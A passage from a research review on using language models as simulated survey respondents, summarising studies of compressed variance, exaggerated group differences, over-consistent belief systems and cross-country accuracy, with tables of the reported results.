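The simulated answers show "variance compression" on average, but the average is a poor guide to any single question because questions differ widely. When Gemini answered whether most people can be trusted, the persona alone produced a variance of 1.21, more than the entire variance among real people, while the persona explained only 0.17 of the human variance. Both models also gave more varied answers than people did on whether children should learn obedience and on loyalty to leaders. On interest in politics, the models' answers varied less than people's. A third of the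 real participants were "quite interested", compared with 80 percent of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's. One in five real participants had no interest at all, but almost no simulated respondents did.

Much of the variation between simulated profiles doesn't match any real difference. As reported earlier, the models' answers correlated at only 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answers of similar people. Squaring these correlations and multiplying by the models' total variance suggests that roughly half of the persona-driven variation in Gemini's answers follows real differences between people, and somewhat less in GPT-5-mini's. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it explains why personas can strongly affect the models' answers while predictions for individuals remain weak.

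The invented part follows a pattern in which the models relied heavily on values in the persona that sounded like the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, the rating for caring for nature accounted for 25 percent of what the regression could predict about real people, compared with 54 percent for Gemini and 62 percent for GPT-5-mini. On reducing income differences, the rating for equal treatment accounted for 14 percent for real people, 48 percent for Gemini and 67 percent for GPT-5-mini. Among real people, country of residence accounted for more than these ratings on both questions.

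If the same few values drive many answers, those answers will move together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which counts how many independent patterns a set of answers contains:

participation ratio = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the variance along one independent pattern in the correlations among the questions. For two questions, the ratio is 2 if they are unrelated, 1.6 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they always get the same answer. For the 15 questions, the ratio was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. A simulated respondent's other answers are therefore much easier to predict from a few of its answers than a real person's are.

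Laurent Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so readers should be more cautious about the paper's favourable conclusions than its unfavourable ones. The paper advises against using simulated respondents as copies of individuals, and recommends them for exploring ideas, testing questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population. Its data only weakly support comparing segments. Gemini's differences between profiles were twice the real size on trust in other people and about a quarter of the real size on interest in politics. The design is also limited because every prompt was in English and described the respondent as "a consumer", and because the 21 values always came last, right before the question, which may have increased their influence.

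### The same fault in other surveys

In an early paper on synthetic replacements for human survey data, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's averages were close to those of the American National Election Studies, but its answers varied less, and the links between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) complain that later researchers have mostly cited the paper as proof that models get the averages right.

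Their own study compares about 30 models with the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a US academic survey, on 30 policy questions. The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error across those questions, in percentage points.

| Group | Respondents | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 |
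| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 |

The error for the whole sample is smaller than the error for any party because errors in opposite directions cancel when the parties are combined. The parties' errors average about 21 points when weighted by size, which is twice the error for the whole sample, so a client who bought only the national figures would not have seen how large they were.

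Shor and colleagues conclude that the models do badly on rare groups such as Black Republicans. But for GPT-3.5 the problem appears to be party, since its error is slightly lower for Black Republicans than for White Republicans. Race does seem to matter among Democrats. All 31 models in the party comparison had a higher median error for Republicans than for Democrats.

The researchers then estimated each real and simulated respondent's position on a single political scale from all their answers at once. Of 27 models, 26 put the parties further apart than the real survey did. The typical exaggeration was 120 percent for small models that run on a home computer and about 260 percent for large and commercial ones. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its numbers may change. The researchers also tested the effect of the order of facts in a persona, which was fixed in the European personas. When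 they shuffled the facts in 200 personas 100 times, GPT-3.5's support for allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 percent.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) found much the same, although it was written for Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people and so has the opposite commercial interest to Florès's company. Morris built a persona for each of 1,500 US adults in a June 2025 survey and tried several OpenAI models. The best, GPT-4o mini, was off by an average of 4 points on the national percentages and 8 points for subgroups by race and age. It put Black Americans' disapproval of President Trump at 85 percent, while 70 percent of the real Black respondents disapproved. A representative sample of 1,500 adults contains roughly 180 Black respondents, so the human figure has a margin of error of about ±7 points, and the model's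 15-point error is about twice that.

Morris also asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. This debate was newer than the model's training data and doesn't divide neatly along party lines. Of the real respondents, 28 percent wanted to limit the rules, 43 percent wanted to keep them and 29 percent didn't know. The simulated figures were 59, 41 and 0 percent, which put the wrong side ahead and left out the undecided.

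In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined how such errors would affect decisions. Marketing and policy teams often want to know which group scores highest on an attitude, and by how much. The paper tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. With Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real one on the US survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Sonnet named the wrong top group in 50 percent of the US comparisons and 72 percent of the World Values Survey comparisons. In 28 percent of the World Values Survey comparisons, it showed a gap of at least 25 points where real people differed by 10 or less.

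Simulated data can greatly exaggerate the differences between groups on individual questions. Among Americans, the share with a great deal of confidence in banks varies between 13 and 24 percent across seven political categories, from the most liberal to the most conservative. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in real answers, but explained up to 67 percent in the simulated data. Education groups around the world differ by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points.

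The typical figures are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues calculated the human gaps from full surveys of many thousands of people and the simulated ones from about 100 personas per question. That is about 14 personas in each of seven political categories. If every persona answered yes or no by tossing a coin, the highest and lowest of seven such groups would still be about 36 points apart on average. Simulated answers are less random than that, so the real distortion is smaller, but it makes gaps look larger and may account for some of the wrong top groups. It can't account for the result on banks, since political views would explain only about 6 percent of the variation among 100 personas by chance alone.

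Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The table was right for 59 percent of individuals on the US questions, and the best model only matched it. On the world values questions, the table was right for 39 percent, and the models for between 17 and 25 percent when they gave a single answer. Like the random forest in the Eurobarometer study, the table had the advantage of drawing on real answers.

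With small models, a persona may have almost no useful effect. Taday Morocho and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B personas with eight facts each, such as age, income, religion and ethnicity. Adding the persona changed how often Llama gave the real respondent's answer from 37.0 to 36.6 percent, and Qwen from 39.1 to 39.8 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, and random guessing would have scored 27 percent. Both models were less accurate for Black respondents than for White ones, with or without the persona. The large changes for underrepresented groups, mentioned earlier, may partly be noise, since a handful of answers can move the score of a very small group a lot. Llama-2-13B is old and Qwen3-4B is very small, so these results apply more to low-cost simulations than to those using current models.

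### Opinions that fit together too well

People's political opinions are less consistent than party programmes. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the minority who follow politics closely hold opinions that line up across issues. Researchers call this consistency "constraint", and it is high if one answer predicts all the others.

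In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint by the share of all variation that lies along a single dimension, such as a left-to-right scale, and by how strongly all the answers depend on one another. Simulated respondents showed substantially more constraint than real people. When the researchers removed the variation that the personas' demographic traits could explain, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so much of the models' constraint came from those traits. The models also put too much weight on the leading dimension and lacked the weaker patterns that cut across it.

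Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured this in more recent models. In one of their three surveys, 622 Americans recruited from an online marketplace for small jobs answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Most of them answered again ten days later. The personas specified age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the value is the same as in the human data, and the column for two human samples shows how far such ratios differ from 1 by chance across the three surveys.

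| Ratio to real people | Two human samples | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 0.98 to 1.08 | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 0.98 to 1.09 | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within each party | 1.00 to 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 1.01 to 1.20 | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

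This is stronger evidence than the segment comparison by Chen and colleagues, because Bang and colleagues used samples of equal size for people and models. The two open models showed the same pattern on the General Social Survey and on a survey about federal spending. GPT-6.1-Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI and the most advanced of the three, did worst on every row. Its result is not quite comparable, though, because it answered all of a persona's questions together, while the open models answered them one at a time. A model that has its earlier answers in context may make later ones agree with them.

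This can seriously distort an analysis. A researcher who wants to know whether people who support climate policy also support more spending on veterans would find a strong link in the silicon sample and a weak one in the population. Correct percentages for every question don't prevent this. After Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match the human totals for each question, correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.5 times too high for Qwen and 2.4 times too high for Gemma. The respondent coverage gap, which compares whole sets of answers, also reflects this problem.

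### Why it happens

There are three main explanations for the fault, and no study has separated them cleanly.

Post-training is the best-supported explanation. A model trained to be an assistant learns to give one good answer where it could have given several. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human preferences clearly reduced the variety of a model's output. Jang and colleagues found the same for simple choices in their work on random draws, described earlier.

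A model that always gives the most likely answer for a persona will reduce variety within groups and exaggerate the differences between them, even without stereotyping. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another favour a policy. If the model always gives each group's most common answer, simulated support will be 100 percent in the first group and 0 percent in the second, and the gap will grow from 20 points to 100.

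Suchecki and Florès cite a study by Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026) that used Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel to compare base models directly with their post-trained versions on the same questions. The base models' answers were distributed more like the human answers and preserved more of the differences between demographic groups.

But the most-likely-answer effect can't fully explain the exaggerated differences between subgroups. Chen and colleagues also had their models state a percentage for every option, which avoids the problem of choosing one answer. The overall percentages then came much closer to the human ones, but demographics still explained too much of the variance. For Sonnet 4.6 on the US questions, the excess was typically about 10 percentage points with stated percentages and 8 with single answers. The model seems to exaggerate group differences even when it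 describes a group and doesn't have to imitate a member of it.

That points to the training text as the cause. People who write about politics online are probably the engaged minority whose opinions do line up, and journalists write about the issues on which parties disagree. A model that learned what conservatives think from such text would get the direction of party differences right but their size wrong. Shor and colleagues note that people also overestimate how polarised the public is, and that error could carry into what they write. The reliance on similar-sounding values fits this explanation too, since a person who cares about nature but feels no responsibility for the climate is less likely to appear in a text than in a survey. However, nobody has tested the explanation by changing the training text, and the failures on trust and obedience in Europe have little to do with American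 party politics.

There is little evidence so far that better models will solve the problem. Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku 4.5, GPT-6.1-Sol did worse than two much smaller open models, and in the draft by Shor and colleagues, larger models simulated a wider gap between the parties. The larger models in that draft also predicted individual answers slightly better, so a model can be more accurate about individuals and still exaggerate group differences more.

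### Whether more information about the person helps

The remaining explanation is that a line or two about someone's age, sex and party gives the model too little information. This is certainly why models can't predict individuals well, but it doesn't explain the missing variety within groups or the inflated gaps between them well. A perfect simulation given only a person's age would show small differences between age groups and large ones within them, as real age groups do. A prompt with little information should lead to more variety within groups, but the models produce less.

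Two lines of research have tested how much detailed information about individuals improves simulations, and they disagree. In the study of 1,052 US adults described earlier, Park and colleagues built simulated respondents from two-hour interviews and survey answers, which raised accuracy from 60.4 to 72.8 percent. That closed about two-thirds of the gap to 79.5 percent, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

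Peng and colleagues (2026) found hardly any benefit from using a person's survey answers rather than demographics alone. According to Suchecki and Florès, they ran 19 preregistered studies with "digital twins", each built to simulate one person from that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full set of answers and 0.746 with demographics alone. Florès reanalysed the dataset behind these twins and also found no gain in accuracy, which was 0.757 with up to 500 answers and 0.765 with demographics alone, although the sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation.

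Several differences between the studies could account for this. Suchecki and Florès suggest that the form of the information may matter, since people explain their opinions in an interview, while a list of answers contains no reasons. The tasks also differ. Park and colleagues predicted answers to the General Social Survey, whose questions about work, religion, politics and family overlap with what people talk about in a long conversation about their lives. The twins had to answer as participants in 19 separate studies, and a person's past answers may be less useful for predicting those responses. If so, rich personas should help when the new question resembles what the researcher already knows about the person and help little otherwise. No one has yet tested both kinds of information on the same tasks.

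Adding examples of other people's answers can make simulations less accurate. Morris put 50 real respondents' personas and answers into the prompt, hoping the model would pick up the pattern. The average error on the national percentages rose from 4 to 6 points, and the correlation between real and simulated subgroup results fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

### Attempts to put the variety back

The obvious remedies are to raise the temperature, to tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or to invent a life story for each persona. Bang and colleagues tested all of these. Correlations between unrelated issues did fall, but mainly because each persona answered more at random. Noise always lowers correlations, in a way that psychologists have known for a century:

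observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B)

Reliability here is the correlation between people's answers to the same question on two occasions. If two opinions have an underlying correlation of 0.6 and the question measuring each has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.3. So if a silicon sample's opinions correlate far too strongly, adding random variation to its answers can make those correlations look human.

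In the second round of interviews ten days later, Qwen's simulated respondents reached only 33 to 59 percent of the human level of reliability with these remedies. Anyone using them to study opinion change would have seen about twice as much change as there was. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, the correlations rose again. Random answers don't reproduce the lasting ways in which real people differ from their party.

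Bang and colleagues therefore give each persona lasting differences before it answers anything:

1. They draw a level of political engagement at random: high for 25 percent of personas, middling for 35 percent and low for 40 percent.
2. They draw how much the persona cares about six broad values, such as tradition and security, independently of party.
3. For each area of policy, they may add that the persona's views are more liberal or more conservative than those of people with similar politics. Highly engaged personas never deviate like this, and the least engaged do so in about 80 percent of policy areas, in line with Converse's account.
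4. They sharpen the model's answer probabilities so that a persona answers the same way when asked twice. With the setting they chose, odds of 60 to 40 become about 94 to 6.
5. They adjust the results to match human percentages for each question, either overall or within each party.

Sharpening on its own makes matters worse because ordinary personas of the same party all give the party's most common answers. It works here because the personas already differ from one another.

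The researchers scored each method by the total difference between simulated and human correlations across all pairs of questions. On the 14-question survey, two samples of real people differed by 1.10. Qwen scored 1.68 with the new personas, whose answers were 95 percent as reliable as those of humans. The ordinary remedies scored between 1.46 and 1.87, but their respondents answered erratically. After the researchers sharpened those answers, the scores rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. At equal reliability, the new method had the lowest error for both open models on all three surveys. Its error was still higher than that of a second human sample in every case, and the gains with GPT-6.1-Sol were partial.

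The method doesn't give the model any more information about who deviates from the party line or on which issues. The deviations are random draws from a rule that the researchers took from political science, so a simulated Republican with liberal views on veterans' care doesn't correspond to any particular person. The correct gap between the parties in the main test also came from human data, through the last step. The method seems useful for testing how an analysis will behave on realistic data, but the simulated sample can't reveal new facts about how opinions are connected.

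Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, train one model on single questions to learn how often people choose each answer, and a second on whole questionnaires from real respondents to learn which answers occur in the same person. The second model then writes 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated respondent, and a statistical procedure selects among these so that the percentages for each question match the first model's estimates. Because the procedure keeps or drops whole questionnaires and never changes a single answer, it preserves the links between a respondent's answers.

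They tested this on the 21 values questions of the European Social Survey and on 12 questions about their own abilities that teachers had answered in an international survey. Among other things, they measured the average error in Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a questionnaire's reliability, which normally falls between 0 and 1 for human questionnaires. For European countries not in the training data, the error was 0.49 when they trained a model on single questions only and 0.03 with the combined method. When both the countries and the questions were new, the errors were 0.38 and 0.08. The combined method was also at least as accurate on single questions in most of the tests.

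With questionnaires from only 1,000 respondents, the full method had an error of 0.07 on new questions, compared with 0.41 for a model trained on single questions. But each test measured only one narrow attitude, so the results don't show whether the method would also stop a simulated respondent's views on taxes from predicting its views on veterans. The four main measures also leave out the gaps between demographic groups.

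## Replications across countries and languages

Most studies of simulated surveys rely on American respondents, while the big international surveys exist mainly to compare countries. A researcher who simulates one question in many countries may want each country's average answer, the ranking of the countries, or the differences among people within a country, and a simulation can get one of these right and the others wrong.

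Suppose people in three countries rate their trust in the police at 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 on average, and a silicon sample gives 6.8, 7.0 and 7.2. The simulated averages are in the right order and correlate perfectly with the real ones, but they make people in the least trusting country appear to trust the police almost as much as people in the most trusting one. The averages also don't show which people within each country trust the police.

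### Thirty countries in the European Social Survey

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) is the fullest test of all three. It uses round 11 of the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries, and 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, health and happiness. Wang drew 685 real participants per country, the number available in the smallest national sample, and described each in English with 20 facts, including country, age, education, income and political leaning. Two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answered every question for every persona.

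For each question, Wang correlated the 30 real country averages with the 30 simulated ones. The median correlation across the 42 questions was 0.44 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.98, so noise in the human data can't explain the models' low correlations. Qwen did best on questions about trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, with correlations near 0.8.

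The same data look much better when all 1,260 pairs of country and question go into a single correlation, which is 0.82. But in any country, a question with a scale from 0 to 10 usually has a higher average than one with a scale from 1 to 4, and any simulation that stays within the scales reproduces that difference. A high pooled correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell countries apart.

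On 11 questions, Qwen's ranking of the countries correlated negatively with the real one. The lowest correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, the numbers ran opposite to the wording, so that, for example, a low number meant more agreement. For most questions, Wang's prompts gave only the range, such as 1 to 5, while human participants see a card that explains the numbers. In a follow-up on 22 questions, Wang named the two ends of each scale in words, and Qwen's median correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.65. The model had linked the countries to roughly the right attitudes but used the scale backwards. Benchmarks that present their scales differently may give different results for this reason alone.

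### What the country's name contributes

Wang then added and removed facts to find out which part of the persona produced the ranking. These are Qwen's results with the original number-only scales:

| Facts in the persona | Median correlation of country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |
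| All facts except country and region | 0.34 |

Adding the country's name raised the correlation from zero to 0.52, and the name alone did just as well. No other fact did nearly as well. Adding a person's politics or income to the short persona lowered the correlation, although both are relevant to many of the questions. Two identical runs differed by about 0.06 on a typical question, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

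The last row shows that personas without a country still ranked countries to some extent. The survey records education, marital status and work in categories whose mix varies from country to country, so these details can hint at the missing country. A simple program that Wang trained on the personas correctly guessed the country 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent by chance.

In another run, Wang named the wrong country in every persona. On questions whose scales ran in the expected direction, the median correlation with the persona's real country was 0.34, compared with 0.40 when no country was named and 0.56 when the right one was. The simulated answers did not match the falsely named country much better, even though they should have if the name alone determined them. The other facts in the persona evidently matter a little, at least when they conflict with the name.

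Wang calls the effect of the name a "country-level assumption", a single expectation that does not change with the details of the person. The expectation could come from published survey results in the training text or from stereotypes, and Wang's design can't separate the two. People also share images of nations that can be wrong. Wang cites a 2005 study of 49 cultures in which people agreed on each nation's typical character, but their descriptions did not match the average personality that tests measured there.

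Some evidence suggests that models contain some information about national values beyond what geography can predict. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how similarly three models internally represent pairs of countries and how similarly people in those countries answered the World Values Survey. The two measures were correlated across 903 pairs of 43 countries. Controlling for world region and the distance between countries lowered the correlation by only about 0.06 to 0.10. This result does not show how well models can answer a question for any one country.

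### Why the neighbours' average matters

A correlation of 0.52 may reflect less knowledge than it seems to, because European attitudes follow regional patterns that a much simpler method can exploit. Without using a language model, Wang estimated each country's average on a question as the average of the other countries in its region. A second version used both region and national income per head.

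| Method | Median correlation of country averages | Typical error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with all 20 facts | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region and national income | 0.62 | 0.052 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, Qwen's typical error is 1.8 points and the neighbours' is less than 0.6. The neighbours' average was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. Its advantage in ranking is less certain, because Qwen scored 0.52 with only the country's name, which is within the noise of the neighbours' 0.55. Naming the ends of the scales might have put Qwen ahead. But misread scales can't explain most of the errors in the averages, since only 13 of the 42 questions had reversed scales.

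Qwen got the averages wrong in two ways. Its simulated averages were too high overall in every country, by between 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. They also varied only 28 percent as much between countries as the real averages did. Lin's concordance coefficient, which Wang used alongside the ordinary correlation *r*, penalises both faults:

concordance = 2 *r* *s₁* *s₂* / (*s₁*² + *s₂*² + *d*²)

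Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the spreads of the real and simulated country averages, and *d* is the distance between their overall means. If *d* were zero, a simulated spread 28 percent as large as the real one would cut the concordance to about half of *r*. On the typical question the concordance was only 13 percent of *r*, so the difference in means accounted for much of the reduction. The example of the three police forces shows both the narrower spread and the shifted mean.

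The neighbours' average matters because a researcher could use it instead of the model. Anyone checking a simulation against an international survey already has the answers from other countries. If those answers predict the missing country better than the model does, the model has added nothing to them, however high its correlation. The earlier comparisons with a random forest and a lookup table applied the same test to predictions about individuals.

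The comparison favours the neighbours in one respect, since they supply real answers to the question being simulated. No such answers exist for a question that no survey has asked. Wang allows exploratory rankings when comparable countries have no data, but only for topics on which simulation has already matched a human benchmark, so the researcher must generalise from old questions to a new one. The evidence on fine-tuning below suggests that this is harder than generalising to a new country.

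The problem also appears in larger models. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys of the United States and Canada, using groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. The answers were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models made group differences too small on some topics and too large on others, which fits the inflated gaps on World Values Survey questions described earlier.

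*Beyond WEIRD* used GPT-4 to simulate people in the labour force in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) On average, GPT-4's answers were fairly similar to the human ones in all three countries. However, the correlations across the full set of questions tended to be weaker in the two Gulf states, and the simulated respondents leaned towards positive answers in every country.

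### People within a country

Wang found that the simulations could barely predict individuals' answers. The median within-country correlation between a person's real and simulated answers was 0.028 at best. A regression using only age, gender, education, income and left–right position reached 0.21, though the language model had the same five facts. When Wang repeated the simulation, 95 percent of the variation among Qwen's respondents within a country was random variation between runs, so the personas accounted for very little of it. Naming the ends of the scales raised the within-country correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions, still far below the regression.

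These figures are worse than the 0.28 and 0.26 that Suchecki and Florès found on the same survey programme. Their personas included ratings of personal values, and differences between the 28 countries in their pooled sample probably contributed to the result. Their stronger models may also explain part of the gap. Wang's near-zero result is therefore best read as a finding about small models with ordinary demographic personas.

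A model does not predict individuals better in countries whose averages it reproduces well. For Switzerland, the simulated and real averages across the 42 questions correlated at 0.91, but the correlation for individuals was 0.014. For Israel, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.077. Ranking countries by one measure gave the opposite order to the other in 232 of the 435 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

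Personas can also make individual predictions look more accurate than they are by accidentally including information that the questions ask for. An earlier version of Wang's personas had 27 facts, seven of which overlapped with the questions. One was the number of people the participant could discuss personal matters with. Simulated and real answers to that question correlated at 0.854 when the persona included this fact and at 0.038 when it didn't.

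Two larger comparisons point the same way. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. Ordinary regressions beat all four, and according to Wang the models did better for people in Western and English-speaking countries. In *SocioBench* (2025), which draws on about 480,000 survey records from more than 30 countries, models simulating individuals were 30 to 40 percent accurate. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the most common answer.

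### Chile, Taiwan and Singapore

Single-country studies report results from excellent to poor, but they measure different things. Three recent ones compare as follows:

| | Chile | Taiwan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survey | 1,482 people interviewed in person, August to September 2024 | 1,206 people interviewed by telephone after the January 2024 elections | 2,012 people in the World Values Survey |
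| Simulated questions | 16, on the economy, politics and trust | 14, on politics and government | 27, on immigration and ethical norms |
| Persona | Demographics, with or without political interest and ideology | Five demographic facts, 28 of the person's own answers, and the spread of answers in the population | 14 demographic facts |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 | gpt-oss 120B, Qwen3.5 27B, Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.4 |
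| Main measure | Accuracy and F1 score | Share of answers that match the person's exactly | Error of the average, and share of exact matches |

The Chilean study, *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025), looks best. It compared simulated answers with those from a national probability survey that had a response rate of 61.3 percent. Accuracy and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, were above 0.90 for some combinations of model and trust question. Performance was uneven elsewhere, including on the question about the country's economic situation. Simulated and real answers matched best for people aged 45 to 59.

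An accuracy above 0.90 is suspiciously high. In the study of 1,052 Americans described earlier, people repeated their own answers only 79.5 percent of the time, so a model should not normally predict individuals better than that on questions with four options. The accuracy is probably this high because nearly everyone gave the same answer to some of the trust questions. González-Bustamante and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead in such cases, because a model that always predicts the majority answer scores well without identifying anyone in the minority.

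The Taiwanese study, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), makes that comparison directly. It gave each model a person's answers to 28 questions and asked it to predict the same person's answers to 14 others. Each of the 14 was related to at least one of the 28. For example, a person's rating of one presidential candidate helped predict their rating of another.

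| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics only | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest with demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues stress that the best model came within about 6 points of a random forest trained on roughly 960 people from the same survey, although the model had seen no complete examples. That is a fair achievement, but always giving the most common answer scores 46.6 percent, and the prompts told the models how the population had answered. Qwen improved on that baseline by 5.5 points, less than half the random forest's gain of 11.7.

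Accuracy also varied widely by subject. Averaged over the three models, it was 67 percent on which party would best improve welfare, a question closely tied to party loyalty. On where people stand between Taiwanese independence and unification with China, it was 23 percent, while the random forest reached 56 percent. Exact matches are hard on that question's 11-point scale, but the random forest was scored on the same scale. Ku and colleagues suspected that safety training made the models hedge on this sensitive topic. When they tested versions altered to remove the tendency to refuse, accuracy on the question rose for Gemma and fell for gpt-oss, which gives the idea little support.

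*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) simulated each of 2,012 participants in Singapore 30 times. The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, and by more on immigration than on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 2, real Singaporeans averaged 0.52 on whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees, while the simulated average was 1.76 when each block of questions had its own prompt. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, the real average for divorce was 4.1 and the simulated average was 6.0.

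About 40 percent of the simulated answers matched the real person's. This is hard to compare with Taiwan's 52 percent because there is no baseline and the Singaporean personas contained none of the person's other answers. Some matches were probably easy. On seven of the 19 ethical questions, including theft, bribery and terrorism, the simulated average was 1.00, so practically every simulated respondent chose "never justifiable". Most real people presumably did too, but the real averages were between 1.3 and 2.5, which means the simulation missed the minority who gave other answers.

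Putting all the questions into one prompt took 3 seconds per simulated respondent instead of 20, and the matches were slightly better. Lam and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues (2026), in which answers were most accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44.

The three studies can't show whether models simulate Chileans better than Singaporeans, because the studies also differ in their questions, personas and measures. The variation within each study is more informative. Answers are easy to simulate when they follow party loyalty or when one answer dominates, and hard to simulate when personal views vary widely.

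### The language of the prompt and the name of the country

Researchers can prompt a model to simulate respondents from a country by naming the country in the persona or by writing the prompt in the country's language. Many designs do both. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, for example, reran a survey of economic preferences covering 74 countries and 42 languages, with prompts that combined a person's demographics, location, local language and locally adjusted incentives. This is a sensible way to copy the human survey, but a match or mismatch with the human results can't be attributed to any one of these elements.

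Early studies concentrated on the effect of naming a country. Using a set of global opinion questions they published in 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that a model's default answers resembled those of some countries more than others. According to Wang's summary, naming a country changed the answers but did not bring them into line with those of its people. In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with 107 countries and territories and found that the default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that naming the country improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries with the later models.

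The evidence for prompting in a country's own language is weaker. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested seven models on 64 countries in eight prompt languages. Using the country's language helped, but the effect was small compared with the persistent advantage of Western countries. The match was worst for Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. In a study by Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), a model's moral judgements changed with the prompt language, but the changes did not reproduce the real moral differences between countries.

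One reason may be that a language does not identify a single population. Spanish, Arabic and English are each spoken in many countries with different attitudes, and Singapore uses several languages. Translation also alters the question, as with the Lithuanian questionnaire discussed earlier. If a simulated average changes when the researcher switches from English to Arabic, the change could come from the wording, from the model's weaker command of Arabic or from a real association with Arab countries. Separating these causes requires a design that varies the language and the country's name independently and compares the results with human answers.

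Some researchers take a third approach, choosing a model built in the country they want to simulate. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested this with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the Polish model Bielik 11B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on one World Values Survey question, which asks how important God is in a person's life, from 1 to 10. Their 63 personas came from the United States, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the survey wave did not include it. No model did best on its home country. Qwen was furthest off on Chinese people, by 0.436 on a measure from 0 to 1, meaning its answers would have to move by almost 4 points on average to match the real ones. Since Qwen was by far the smallest model, the result is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

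A model that matches the country can still help when combined with other choices. *A Multi-Factor Evaluation of Fidelity in LLM-Based Cross-Cultural Surrogates* varied the prompt wording, the use of culturally matched models and the number of models while trying to reproduce a known difference between Chinese and American participants. Five of the eight set-ups reproduced the difference, and one came close to its real size, but a researcher without the human data could not have known which one.

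### Training models on surveys from other countries

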